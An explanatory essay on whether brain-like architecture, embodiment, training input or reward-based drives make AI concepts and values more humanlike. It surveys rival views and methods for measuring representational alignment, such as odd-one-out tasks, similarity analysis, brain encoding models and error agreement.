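# Does making AI more brain-like or body-like make its concepts and values more humanlike?

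## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

AI researchers disagree about whether a machine built more like a human brain, or one with a body, would form more humanlike concepts and values. Suppose a company promises that its household robot will share its owners' values because the robot's network copies the human cortex and because it has a body. This reasoning has serious defenders, but nobody can test the promise as it stands, because it combines several design choices that a builder can make separately and several results that may not occur together.

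### What the builder chooses

The robot's "network" is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal x by the weight w of its connection, adds up the results and an adjustable constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights usually start out random, and training, rather than an engineer, adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs improve.

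*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, lists the units (for neurons), the weights (for synapses), the curve and the stacking of many layers as principles that deep learning shares with neuroscience. By that standard almost every network in use is brain-like, so calling one brain-like is informative only if the company also says whether the architecture, the learning rule or the innate drives resemble the brain's.

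Architecture is the fixed layout of a network, meaning its kinds of units and how they connect before any learning. The claim that a network copies the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a claim about architecture. For example, the convolutional network, an image-processing design modeled on the mammalian visual system, picks out small features and combines them into larger ones. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights, which are the strengths of the connections. By far the most common is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error at the output, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Biologists have directly observed a simpler rule in living tissue, Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. A company can copy the layout of the cortex and still train the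 network by backpropagation.

Training input is everything the system learns from, such as pictures, text, sound or the robot's own experience in the kitchen. A body here means senses, movement or internal needs that resemble a living creature's. A machine can have some of these without the others. For example, a camera on a wheeled base has senses and movement but no internal needs.

Innate drives come from a different part of the brain than the cortex, which the company says it copied. The cortex does little of use at birth, and experience shapes it from then on. The hypothalamus and brainstem, where hunger, pain and the wish for company start, change much less over a lifetime. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, evolution "hand-coded" their rules, which make food and warmth rewarding, draw a baby's attention to faces and voices, and send the signals that determine what the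 cortex learns. A machine's nearest counterpart is its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes as good or bad for a learning agent. Networks that only predict the next word also train against a score, which belongs in the same category, though it resembles few human drives. Drives are easy to confuse with the body. A robot's battery is part of its body, but the rule that scores a low battery as bad, so that the robot learns to avoid it, functions like hunger.

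### What the company might get

Suppose the robot's owner, who is eighty, falls in the kitchen, gets up unhurt and asks the robot to tell nobody. A robot with humanlike concepts would group the fall with other near-injuries and the request with secrets and promises, as a person would. Inside the network, a concept is a representation, the pattern of activity that encodes an item. The network's concepts are humanlike to the extent that it treats things as similar when people do.

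Representing values is the further ability to predict what people approve of or want. The robot would have to predict that the owner would feel humiliated if the story got out, and that her daughter would want to know. Holding values means being moved to act by such feelings and wishes. A swindler who knows exactly what will touch a victim represents the victim's values very well but does not hold them.

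The company promised that its AI would hold values, and its reasons were that the AI would have a cortex and a body. These are at best reasons to expect humanlike concepts, and the company has given no argument that an AI with humanlike concepts would also hold values.

### Three rival answers

One answer is that design matters most. Zador, Fellous and colleagues make this case in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which draws on a US National Science Foundation workshop held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. They argue that bodies and nervous systems evolved together, so that a fly's vision suits the way it flies, and that current AI lacks anything comparable. Their best example is the word "heavy". A child has spent months picking things up before learning the word, whereas a language model, a network trained to predict text, learns it from the words that appear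 around it. They also write that present systems have no genuine sense of values, and no artificial emotions that would make errors painful and so help the systems learn from them.

The example describes two ways to acquire a concept, but measurements are needed to tell whether the resulting concepts differ. The point about emotions concerns drives more than bodies or brain layout, so copying the cortex and adding hands would not address it.

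A second camp holds that shared input is enough. On this view, concepts pick up regularities in what a learner encounters, and the world contains the same regularities for everyone, so quite different learners should find them. The most general version is the hypothesis that separately trained networks converge on similar representations. The version for text is that people have already written the regularities down. *Understanding AI* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that large bodies of text "somehow mirror the world", and that language models therefore have an elementary grasp of meaning. The argument depends heavily on how text mirrors the world, because text records what people found worth saying, which may leave out the heft of a full saucepan. Text does record praise, blame, apology and complaint in enormous quantity, so training on it seems likely to produce represented values.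 Held values would need a further argument, for instance that a system trained to continue human writing also adopts the motives in it.

The third answer is that drives determine an AI's values, however humanlike its concepts are. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defends this view in *Two subsystems*, part of an online series he last revised in January 2026. He argues that the human cortex and the squirrel cortex are roughly similar learners, and that humans end up pursuing status and squirrels burying nuts mainly because the hypothalamus and brainstem reward different things in each species. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward and the data. He concludes that builders should expect, by default, a machine with a brain-like learning system and radically non-human motives.

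This conclusion depends on the cortex being a fairly general learner, and neuroscientists have not settled how general it is. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone et al., 2016) proposes that the brain optimises many cost functions (scores that learning reduces), which vary by region and age. But it also proposes that the brain's architecture is already matched to the problems an animal faces, which would give built-in structure a larger role. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, concedes that the details of his theory are far from validated.

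### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose somebody tests the robot against a chatbot that learned from text, and the robot predicts what its owners want better than the chatbot does. This result would not settle the disagreement. The two machines differ in architecture, input, body and reward function, and perhaps in learning rule, so someone who thinks design matters most will credit the cortical network and the hands, while someone who believes in shared input will credit the year the robot spent watching the family. Byrnes could reply that the ability to predict owners was never in dispute, and ask what the robot's reward function had trained it to do with the predictions.

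A controlled comparison changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. The experimenter can test architecture by building a second robot with an ordinary network in place of the cortical one, keeping the same body, reward function, learning rule and recordings. If the two robots' concepts differ, the architecture caused the difference, at least in that setting. If a sensitive test finds no difference, the copied cortex had no effect that the test can detect. Changing only the reward function tests the drives answer, which predicts that the two robots will have similar concepts but different values. Replacing only the recordings of family life with a year of warehouse footage tests how much the input matters.

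Such experiments are possible with machines but not with people, since nobody can raise the same child twice with a different cortex. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which describes how scientists use neural networks as models of the brain, treats architecture, dataset, objective and learning rule as separate choices. Its examples include training networks either to categorise objects or to capture their meaning, then comparing how well they model the part of the visual system that recognises objects.

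It is hard to change only a system's body or architecture while holding the rest fixed. Giving a robot a body that moves also changes its input, because its movements determine what it sees. To isolate the effect of movement, an experimenter has to compare the robot with a machine that cannot move but receives the robot's recordings. A new architecture often changes size or skill too, and a network that recognises objects better may seem more humanlike for that reason alone. A finding of no difference is weak evidence unless the same measure has detected a difference elsewhere.

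Factors can also work jointly. For example, a body might matter only to a system with drives that the body can satisfy. Five factors, each with a humanlike and a non-humanlike version, make 2⁵ = 32 possible machines, but changing one factor at a time from a single starting point covers only six. If the starting point is a plain chatbot, none of the six has both a body and drives, so comparing them would not reveal the joint effect. A careful experimenter therefore repeats the comparison from more than one starting point.

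### From the child machine to scaling

The idea that a machine might acquire a humanlike mind by learning dates from the early days of computing. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing took the human brain as his guide and suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine" which education puts in order. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he divided an adult mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience, and proposed building a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that the child's brain held "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected the first attempt to fail, and advised the experimenter to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, which is a controlled comparison of initial states if the teaching is held constant.

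Turing thought a machine could learn without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as proof that education needs only some form of two-way communication between teacher and pupil. Her example is weaker evidence than he thought, because she could touch, move, taste and feel hunger. His argument about reward has held up better. He observed that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information the pupil receives is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments, so most teaching has to happen in other ways. This is an early reason to look for the source of a machine's concepts in its input and the source of its motives elsewhere.

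The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the opposite view of the body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people recognise a pattern through a loose expectation of the whole, which gives the parts their meaning. For example, the same haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who believes it is fresh. In his view, such expectations are part of bodily skill, just as feeling silk requires knowing how to move one's hand. A digital computer following explicit rules lacks this skill and must build up every whole from separately defined details. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already attacked an earlier version of the argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), where he made fun of the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast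 enough to play ping-pong.

Much of this has failed as a prediction about what machines could do. Dreyfus wrote that no one knew how to begin building a machine that takes dictation, and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now take dictation without having a body in his sense. But he was criticizing programs with hand-written rules, and the systems that succeeded learn from examples.

Dreyfus makes a separate argument about values. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland had called hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain "parochial", because one can imagine an intelligent system that lacks them all. Dreyfus replied that nothing would matter without bodily needs, and that no list of goals can replace them, because people often discover what they needed only when they get it. For example, a man who falls in love did not previously need that particular woman. Dictation software is not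 evidence for either side of this dispute, which is similar to the one between Byrnes and those who would rely on a body to give AI humanlike values.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the worry about meaning its standard form. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone would find each word defined only by other words, with no connection to the things they refer to. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, proposed that some words must connect directly to the senses, through learned detectors that pick out, say, horses and stripes. Other words can then get their meaning from these. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra on first sight. Harnad suggested neural networks as the detectors, but warned that it was far from clear what "brainlike" meant.

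A note to the paper adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Training language models has since come close to running that experiment. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad admits that he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but maintains that it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided over whether such models understand. But Harnad's original scheme requires less than many appeals to embodiment do. It requires a link to the senses and sets movement aside, so a network that learns words together with pictures already partly meets it.

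Brain-inspired design peaked in the 2010s. In 2013 the company DeepMind built a system that learned to play Atari video games, partly by replaying past experience much as the hippocampus, a memory structure in the brain, does. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power outperform other methods by a large margin. Many researchers had accepted this by around 2020, as the performance of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, rose predictably with size and data. Sources disagree about how brain-like the transformer is. The Asterisk essay says that it owes little to the brain, while Zador and colleagues trace its attention mechanism to a principle of the cortex.

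Sutton's lesson is about performance. A system can win on every benchmark and still have concepts unlike people's, or have humanlike concepts but different values. But scaling did produce capable networks that learned largely from human text and had no body, and these are real cases on which the three answers differ.

The table lists the five factors in rows and the three outcomes in columns. Each cell names the answers that predict a difference in that outcome when only that factor changes. All three answers predict that input affects concepts, since a system that has never encountered anything like a horse will not have the concept of one. Only the shared-input answer predicts that the other four factors have little effect. These predictions still need to be tested against evidence.

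| Factor changed, the others held fixed | Humanlike concepts | Represented values | Held values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Design | Design | Design |
| Learning rule | Design | Design | Design |
| Training input | All three | All three | Shared input, in its strongest form |
| Body | Design | Design | Design |
| Innate drives (reward function) | Drives, weakly, by steering attention | Drives, weakly, by steering attention | Drives; also design, where it includes emotions |

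## How to measure whether a machine's concepts match human ones

To test whether changing one factor in a machine makes its concepts more humanlike, researchers need to quantify how far the machine and people treat the same things as similar. Such agreement between the insides of two systems is usually called representational alignment. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) note in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it under different names and often duplicate each other's work. Most studies measure it in one of four ways, by comparing the machine with people's choices, their whole pattern of similarities, their brain activity or their mistakes.

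### Odd-one-out judgements

In the simplest measurement, people look at three pictures and pick the one that differs most from the other two. If someone sees a cat, a dog and a candelabra and picks the candelabra, they consider the cat and the dog more similar to each other than either is to the candelabra. Nobody has to rate similarity on a scale, so differences in how people use scales don't affect the results.

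The largest collection of such answers uses THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people. The collection later grew to 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, according to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

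Researchers compute a network's odd-one-out choice from its internal activity. They show it each picture in a triplet and record the activity of the units in one layer as a list of numbers, x. For each pair of pictures, they calculate the cosine similarity, x₁·x₂ / (‖x₁‖ ‖x₂‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the person's.

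Random guessing scores 33.3 per cent. Even a perfect model would score below 100 per cent, because people disagree about some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure this disagreement, the researchers who collected the data gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They concluded that no model could match more than about 67.2 per cent of answers, a limit called the noise ceiling. A network that scores 50 per cent has covered about half the distance from guessing to the ceiling: (50 − 33.3) / (67.2 − 33.3) ≈ 0.49.

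A high score means the network groups pictures of objects roughly as people do. THINGS contains only concrete, nameable objects, so the score doesn't measure whether the network's concepts of things like promises or embarrassment match human ones.

Researchers often add a linear probe, a matrix that stretches and rotates the network's lists of numbers so that its choices match human ones as closely as possible. They then test the probe on pictures not used to fit it. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that this raised scores substantially, even on two other sets of human judgements. The network's numbers apparently already captured many human distinctions but gave them the wrong weight.

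The probe also makes networks harder to tell apart. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this with 20 vision models. The researchers fitted each model to the THINGS answers, used one of them to generate artificial answers, and then checked which of the 20 fitted those answers best. The model that generated the answers should have fitted them best, but it did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of answers to learn from. When two networks score about the same after such fitting, their ranking therefore means little.

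### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems' whole patterns of similarities among a set of items, whereas an odd-one-out score uses three items at a time. The researcher chooses the items and, for each system, fills in a table called a dissimilarity matrix with a number for how differently that system treats each pair. The two systems' similarity score is the correlation between their tables.

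The numbers in the tables can come from people's judgments, brain activity or a network. People can drag pictures around a screen until similar ones lie close together, or the researcher can count how often they separated a pair in the odd-one-out task. For a brain, a scanner records activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the dissimilarity of two items is usually 1 minus the correlation between their patterns of activity. The same calculation works on the units of a network. Because researchers compare only the tables, they don't have to decide which neuron corresponds to which unit. *Representational geometry* points out that this matching can be hard and generally requires a separate set of data.

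Here is an example with four items and invented numbers. Both tables are symmetric, so one grid can hold them, with the human dissimilarities above the diagonal and the machine's below it.

| | Orange | Banana | Basketball | Whistle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Banana | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Basketball | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Whistle | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |

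Four items make six pairs. The next step is to rank the pairs from most to least alike, once for the people and once for the machine, and find the difference d between each pair's two ranks.

| Pair | Human rank | Machine rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, banana | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Basketball, whistle | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Orange, basketball | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Banana, basketball | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
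| Banana, whistle | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange, whistle | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16. Spearman's rank correlation for n pairs is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 96/210 ≈ 0.54. A score of 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. This machine seems to group things by how they look. It puts the orange with the basketball, but doesn't connect the basketball with the whistle, although both belong to sport. The score doesn't show this, so the tables are useful too.

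Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because a scanner's signal may not rise in proportion to neural activity, so only the order of the dissimilarities is safe to compare. For models that predict many ties, they prefer another coefficient, Kendall's τ_A. This is the share of row pairs in the second table that the two systems order the same way, minus the share they order differently. For the fruit and the sports gear, it is (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. Papers that use different coefficients can therefore report different scores for the same data.

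Four items are also far too few for a shuffling test. There are only 24 ways to shuffle their labels, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. The toolbox requires at least 20 items for this test.

The noise ceiling here is a range. The upper edge is the correlation between each person's table and the average of everybody's, which is too high because the average includes that person's own noise, and the lower edge uses the average of everybody else's instead. If the best model falls short of the range, it is missing something. If it reaches the range but the range lies far below 1, the experiment needs better data. Nili and colleagues also warn that statistical significance alone is a very low standard. In their simulated example, all but one of the candidate models met it, several with tiny correlations.

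### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's internal activity. People read or listen to text in a scanner, the network processes the same text, and researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's unit activations to each voxel's response. Researchers often call the accuracy of these predictions a brain score.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, give the procedure in detail for GPT2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI. In one of their experiments people read 384 sentences, and a layer of GPT2-XL yields 1,600 numbers for each sentence. With more weights to adjust than sentences to fit, an ordinary regression could reproduce the data perfectly, noise included, and then fail on new sentences. Ridge regression prevents this by charging a price for large weights. If yᵢ is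 the voxel's response to sentence i and xᵢ is the network's activity, it chooses the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum grows as the predictions get worse, the second grows as the weights get larger, and λ sets how much the second sum counts. With a single unit, the solution is w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 8 and Σx² is 10, the weight is 0.8 with no penalty and 0.4 when λ is 10. The researchers try several values of λ on data set aside for choosing it and keep the best one.

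The regression then predicts responses to sentences that were not used to fit it. Some papers report the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Feghhi and colleagues use R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from always guessing the average). If guessing the average gives an error of 1.00 and the model gives 0.97, R² is 0.03. GPT2-XL scored 0.03 and 0.04 in their two reading experiments.

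Such numbers look tiny partly because scanner data are noisy, so many papers divide by the noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect model would reach given that noise. If the raw correlation is 0.20 and the ceiling is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so this model explains 4 per cent of the variation in the recordings. That is 64 per cent of the attainable 6.25 per cent, not 80 per cent. The corrected score also depends heavily on the ceiling. If the true ceiling were 0.40, the same raw correlation would give 0.50.

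A high brain score shows that something in the network's activity rises and falls with the brain's response, but not what that something is.

### Agreement in errors

Two students who each get 80 per cent in an exam may still think quite differently, but if they get the same questions wrong, that is a sign that they approach the subject in the same way. Researchers apply this idea to pictures by recording each observer's answers and computing Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. If they agree on 84 per cent of pictures, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

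Kappa is hard to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other. If a person is right on 95 per cent of pictures and a network on 60 per cent, the two can agree on at most 65 per cent, even if the network fails every picture that the person fails. They would agree on 59 per cent by chance, so kappa cannot exceed 0.06 / 0.41 ≈ 0.15.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) proposed a measure that avoids this. They take two categories, say boats and cars, and find the direction in a system's activity that best separates them. Each picture's position along that direction, called its decision variable, indicates how boat-like the picture is for that system. They do the same for a second system and correlate the positions within each category. The correlation is high when the boats that are more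 car-like for one system are also more car-like for the other, regardless of how accurate each system is.

Researchers can correct for noise by splitting each system's neurons or units into two halves and measuring how well the halves agree. They then divide the correlation between the two systems by the geometric mean of these two agreement scores. For example, if the correlation between the systems is 0.20 and their halves agree at 0.50 and 0.32, the corrected correlation is 0.20 / √(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.50.

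They applied this to recordings from two macaques looking at 3,200 pictures in eight categories. The monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. Those of 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, correlated with the monkeys' at 0.29 on average. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70).

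In earlier work with Brain-Score, a public benchmark, more accurate networks had instead scored higher, although the trend levelled off. Which of two networks counts as more monkey-like could therefore depend on the measure used. The vision scientist Robert Geirhos and his colleagues had also found, using kappa, that networks trained on larger datasets made more humanlike errors, but 13 such networks averaged only 0.24 on the new measure.

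Qian and colleagues traced part of this second conflict to differences in accuracy. They also found that the earlier method of turning a network's outputs into answers had biased many networks towards the same categories, making them look more alike than they were. When they computed kappa on the monkey data with a better-fitted classifier, the results largely agreed with those from their own measure. The conflict with Brain-Score remains, and data from two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each, are too limited to resolve it.

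### What inflates the brain scores of language models

In the most cited study of language models and the brain, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) computed brain scores for 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL scored highest, and on one dataset its corrected score reached 100 per cent of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores. Untrained transformers, whose weights were still random, also scored surprisingly well, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as a hint that the architecture itself is brain-like. That would support the view that design matters most, since little besides its architecture could explain an untrained network's score.

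Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, re-analysed the same three datasets and found two problems. One is that the original study shuffled the sentences before choosing its test data, so some sentences from a passage were used for fitting and others from the same passage for testing. Brain recordings drift slowly, and neighbouring measurements resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no language and only marks which moments lie close together in the same passage. On shuffled data, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages for testing, the language-free model scored zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The link between next-word prediction and brain score also disappeared among models that take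 context into account.

The other problem is that very simple features predict much of the same brain activity. The position of a word or sentence and the rate at which words arrive accounted for over 98 per cent of what the untrained GPT2-XL could predict. Feghhi and colleagues explain why an untrained network's activity contains this information. They add up the network's activity over all the words in a sentence to get one list of numbers. Each word contributes a slightly positive amount on average, so longer sentences give larger totals. The network also adds a fixed code for each position in the text. A flexible regression picks up both signals, and because the brain's response also varies with length and position, the untrained network predicts some of that response.

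Training adds less than the headline scores suggest. On two of the three datasets, word position and word rate accounted for over 80 per cent of what the trained GPT2-XL predicted. On the third, those two features and a fixed list of numbers for each word did the same. But position is not necessarily a trivial feature. In one dataset, brain activity rises during a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so a model that uses only word position may score as if it tracked comprehension.

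These results come from three small datasets, with ten, five and five participants. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other data and found only one that shuffled. A reviewer of an earlier version of the paper (*Open reviews*, 2025) agreed about the shuffling but warned against dismissing the whole field. The reviewer cited a study of about 100 people in which models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations hold under other measures of similarity and appear only for models trained on human language.

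*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used a much harder test. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of simple features, but none also beat the best of several deliberately meaningless controls, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. The test can detect real structure, since recordings of a brain from one session passed part of it when they were used in place of the model for another session. In a dataset of people listening to a podcast, however, even recordings from another person's brain failed that part, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence that it is unlike a brain.

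Brain scores most plausibly reflect something real but modest, perhaps mostly the meanings of individual words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) fits this interpretation. Language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but the layers that predicted it best were not the ones that theories of prediction or compression would lead us to expect.

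### Easy features can hide hard ones

Even with clean data and fair baselines, similarity scores and regressions share a problem. Both depend most on whatever makes a system's activity vary most, which may not be what matters most to its behaviour.

*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on small networks that learned to answer two unrelated questions about a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a 1, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The networks answered both correctly on new strings. Yet in the last layer before the output, the answer to the easy question explained over 50 per cent of the variance in activity, while the answer to the hard one explained about 5 per cent.

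In a representational similarity analysis, a network that could answer both an easy question and a hard one looked very similar to a network that could answer only the easy question, and very different from one that could answer only the hard question. Even networks trained on the same hard question did not look much alike. This is partly because networks learn easy features first and represent them more strongly. A hard question can also have several solutions that arrange the items differently.

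This casts doubt on noise ceilings too. Researchers often estimate a ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's. If two people solve a hard problem in ways that look different in a scanner, the method counts the difference as noise, and a model can reach the ceiling without solving the problem.

A household robot could match people well on a broad set of items because it separates animals, food and tools, yet still confuse a secret with a promise. That confusion would hardly change its average score. To detect it, a researcher would have to include pairs of situations that differ only in whether they involve a secret or a promise.

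### Similar representations and similar computations

A computation is the series of steps that turns one pattern of activity into the next and finally into behaviour. The four measurements compare patterns or answers, but not these steps. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the gap with homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data. Decrypting the result at any stage gives what the ordinary calculation would have given. A computer working on the encrypted data and one working on the original data therefore perform the same computation, but a similarity analysis would show almost no similarity between their patterns of activity.

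To find out what a network computes, researchers have to intervene on it, for instance by suppressing a feature and checking whether the predicted behaviour fails. Antonello (2026) also argues in *Language Models* that encoding models are correlational and cannot establish causes without further experiments. But researchers can only suppress features they have already found, and they usually find them with the same tools that are biased towards easy features. Sucholutsky and colleagues list how representation relates to computation as an open problem, along with whether making representations more alike also makes behaviour more alike.

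For anyone reading a reported score, these questions do most of the work:

- Do the test items include the concepts that the claim is about? Pictures of objects cannot support a claim about moral concepts.
- What would guessing score, what is the noise ceiling, and what was the score before correction?
- How much fitting took place between the network and the score, and did the researchers test on whole passages or pictures that they had kept out of it?
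- How well do sentence length, word position and a network with random weights do on the same test?
- Does a different measure put the same systems in the same order?
- If the claim is that two systems work in the same way, did anybody intervene on either of them?

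## Changing the architecture of vision models

Architecture is easier to test in vision than elsewhere, because researchers have published hundreds of image networks, many of which differ mainly in layout. Most comparisons involve three layouts. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch. A vision transformer also cuts the image into patches, but it can combine information from any of them, however far apart. An MLP-Mixer also combines information across patches, but with weights that don't depend on the image. The convolutional network has the most brain-like architecture of the three, because cells in the early visual areas also respond to small parts of the view.

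Most of the comparisons concern the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. It starts in V1, which processes simple features such as edges, and passes through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which responds to more complex features and whole objects. If architecture matters most, a convolutional network should match the later areas better than a transformer that learned the same task from the same pictures.

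### Same pictures, different layouts

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) used 224 networks to compare groups that differed in one property at a time, measuring how well each network matched activity in visual cortex. Convolutional networks and transformers matched it about equally well when their other properties were the same. It also made little difference whether networks learned from pictures alone or learned to match pictures with captions. The choice of training pictures had the largest and most consistent effect. This shows that the test could detect some differences, which makes the null result for architecture more believable.

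*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021), by some of the same researchers, had reached a similar conclusion about architecture after comparing 72 networks across 16 regions of the human visual system. Even removing convolution altogether had very little effect on how well a network predicted the brain. But the training task had clear effects, and networks trained to categorise objects or to learn from unlabelled pictures did relatively well. The two papers' findings about task are compatible if they compared different ranges of tasks. Captioning pictures and telling them apart both require a network to register much of what a picture contains, which a narrow task such as removing noise does not.

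Training on more pictures doesn't guarantee a better match to the brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) compared four training sets in each of two architectures. Networks trained on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs, predicted neurons better than those trained on 1.8 million pictures of places, 400 million captioned pictures or 3.5 billion Instagram images. The networks given captioned pictures were also trained on a different task, which may have affected their result. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) held the architecture fixed and found that networks trained on varied objects or places predicted human brain responses better than a network trained only on faces. Variety seems to matter more than number, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) also concludes this from the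 comparison of 224 networks.

### Dimensions that different networks share

Two networks can get the same brain score for different reasons, so it helps to look at what they have in common. A network's activity can vary along thousands of independent dimensions. One might separate animals from everything else, and another bright pictures from dark ones. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 of these dimensions to find which also occur in other networks and in the human brain.

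For each dimension, they fitted a regression to predict it from the activity of another network, and repeated this for every other network in the set. The dimension's universality score was the median correlation. A score near 1 means the other networks also encode the dimension, and a score near 0 means only one network does. To score the dimension's similarity to the brain, they also predicted it from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs.

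One set contained 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Most of their 149,743 dimensions were specific to one network and had no counterpart in the brain, but a small group scored high on both universality (how widely the networks shared a dimension) and brain similarity. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.65 across all the dimensions. It was 0.68 in another set, which contained nine networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks.

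If a brain-like architecture gave a network humanlike dimensions that other architectures lack, those dimensions would have high brain scores and low universality scores. Chen and Bonner found very few dimensions with this combination. When they reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its representational similarity to visual cortex fell little or not at all.

Part of this agreement could come from the measurement. The shared dimensions tend to be the ones along which activity varies most, and the bias towards easy features that Lampinen and colleagues described occurs in both transformers and convolutional networks. Different architectures might therefore share mainly the easy features. When Chen and Bonner compared dimensions of similar variance rank, the correlation for the 19 architectures fell from 0.65 to 0.40, so variance explains some but not all of the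 relationship.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, tested more directly what makes dimensions shared. They showed 22,248 THINGS pictures to 162 networks and calculated how similarly each network treated the pictures in every pair. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions and gave every picture a score of zero or more on each. To compare two networks, they matched the dimensions one to one and measured how closely the pictures' scores agreed. This is stricter than regression, which can combine many dimensions to produce a match. After correction for chance, the most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, which is 64 per cent of the maximum that repeated analyses of a single network would allow.

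The shared dimensions look like concepts. Volunteers looked at the pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether they had a meaning in common, a visual feature, both or neither. They found no pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes along with a visual feature.

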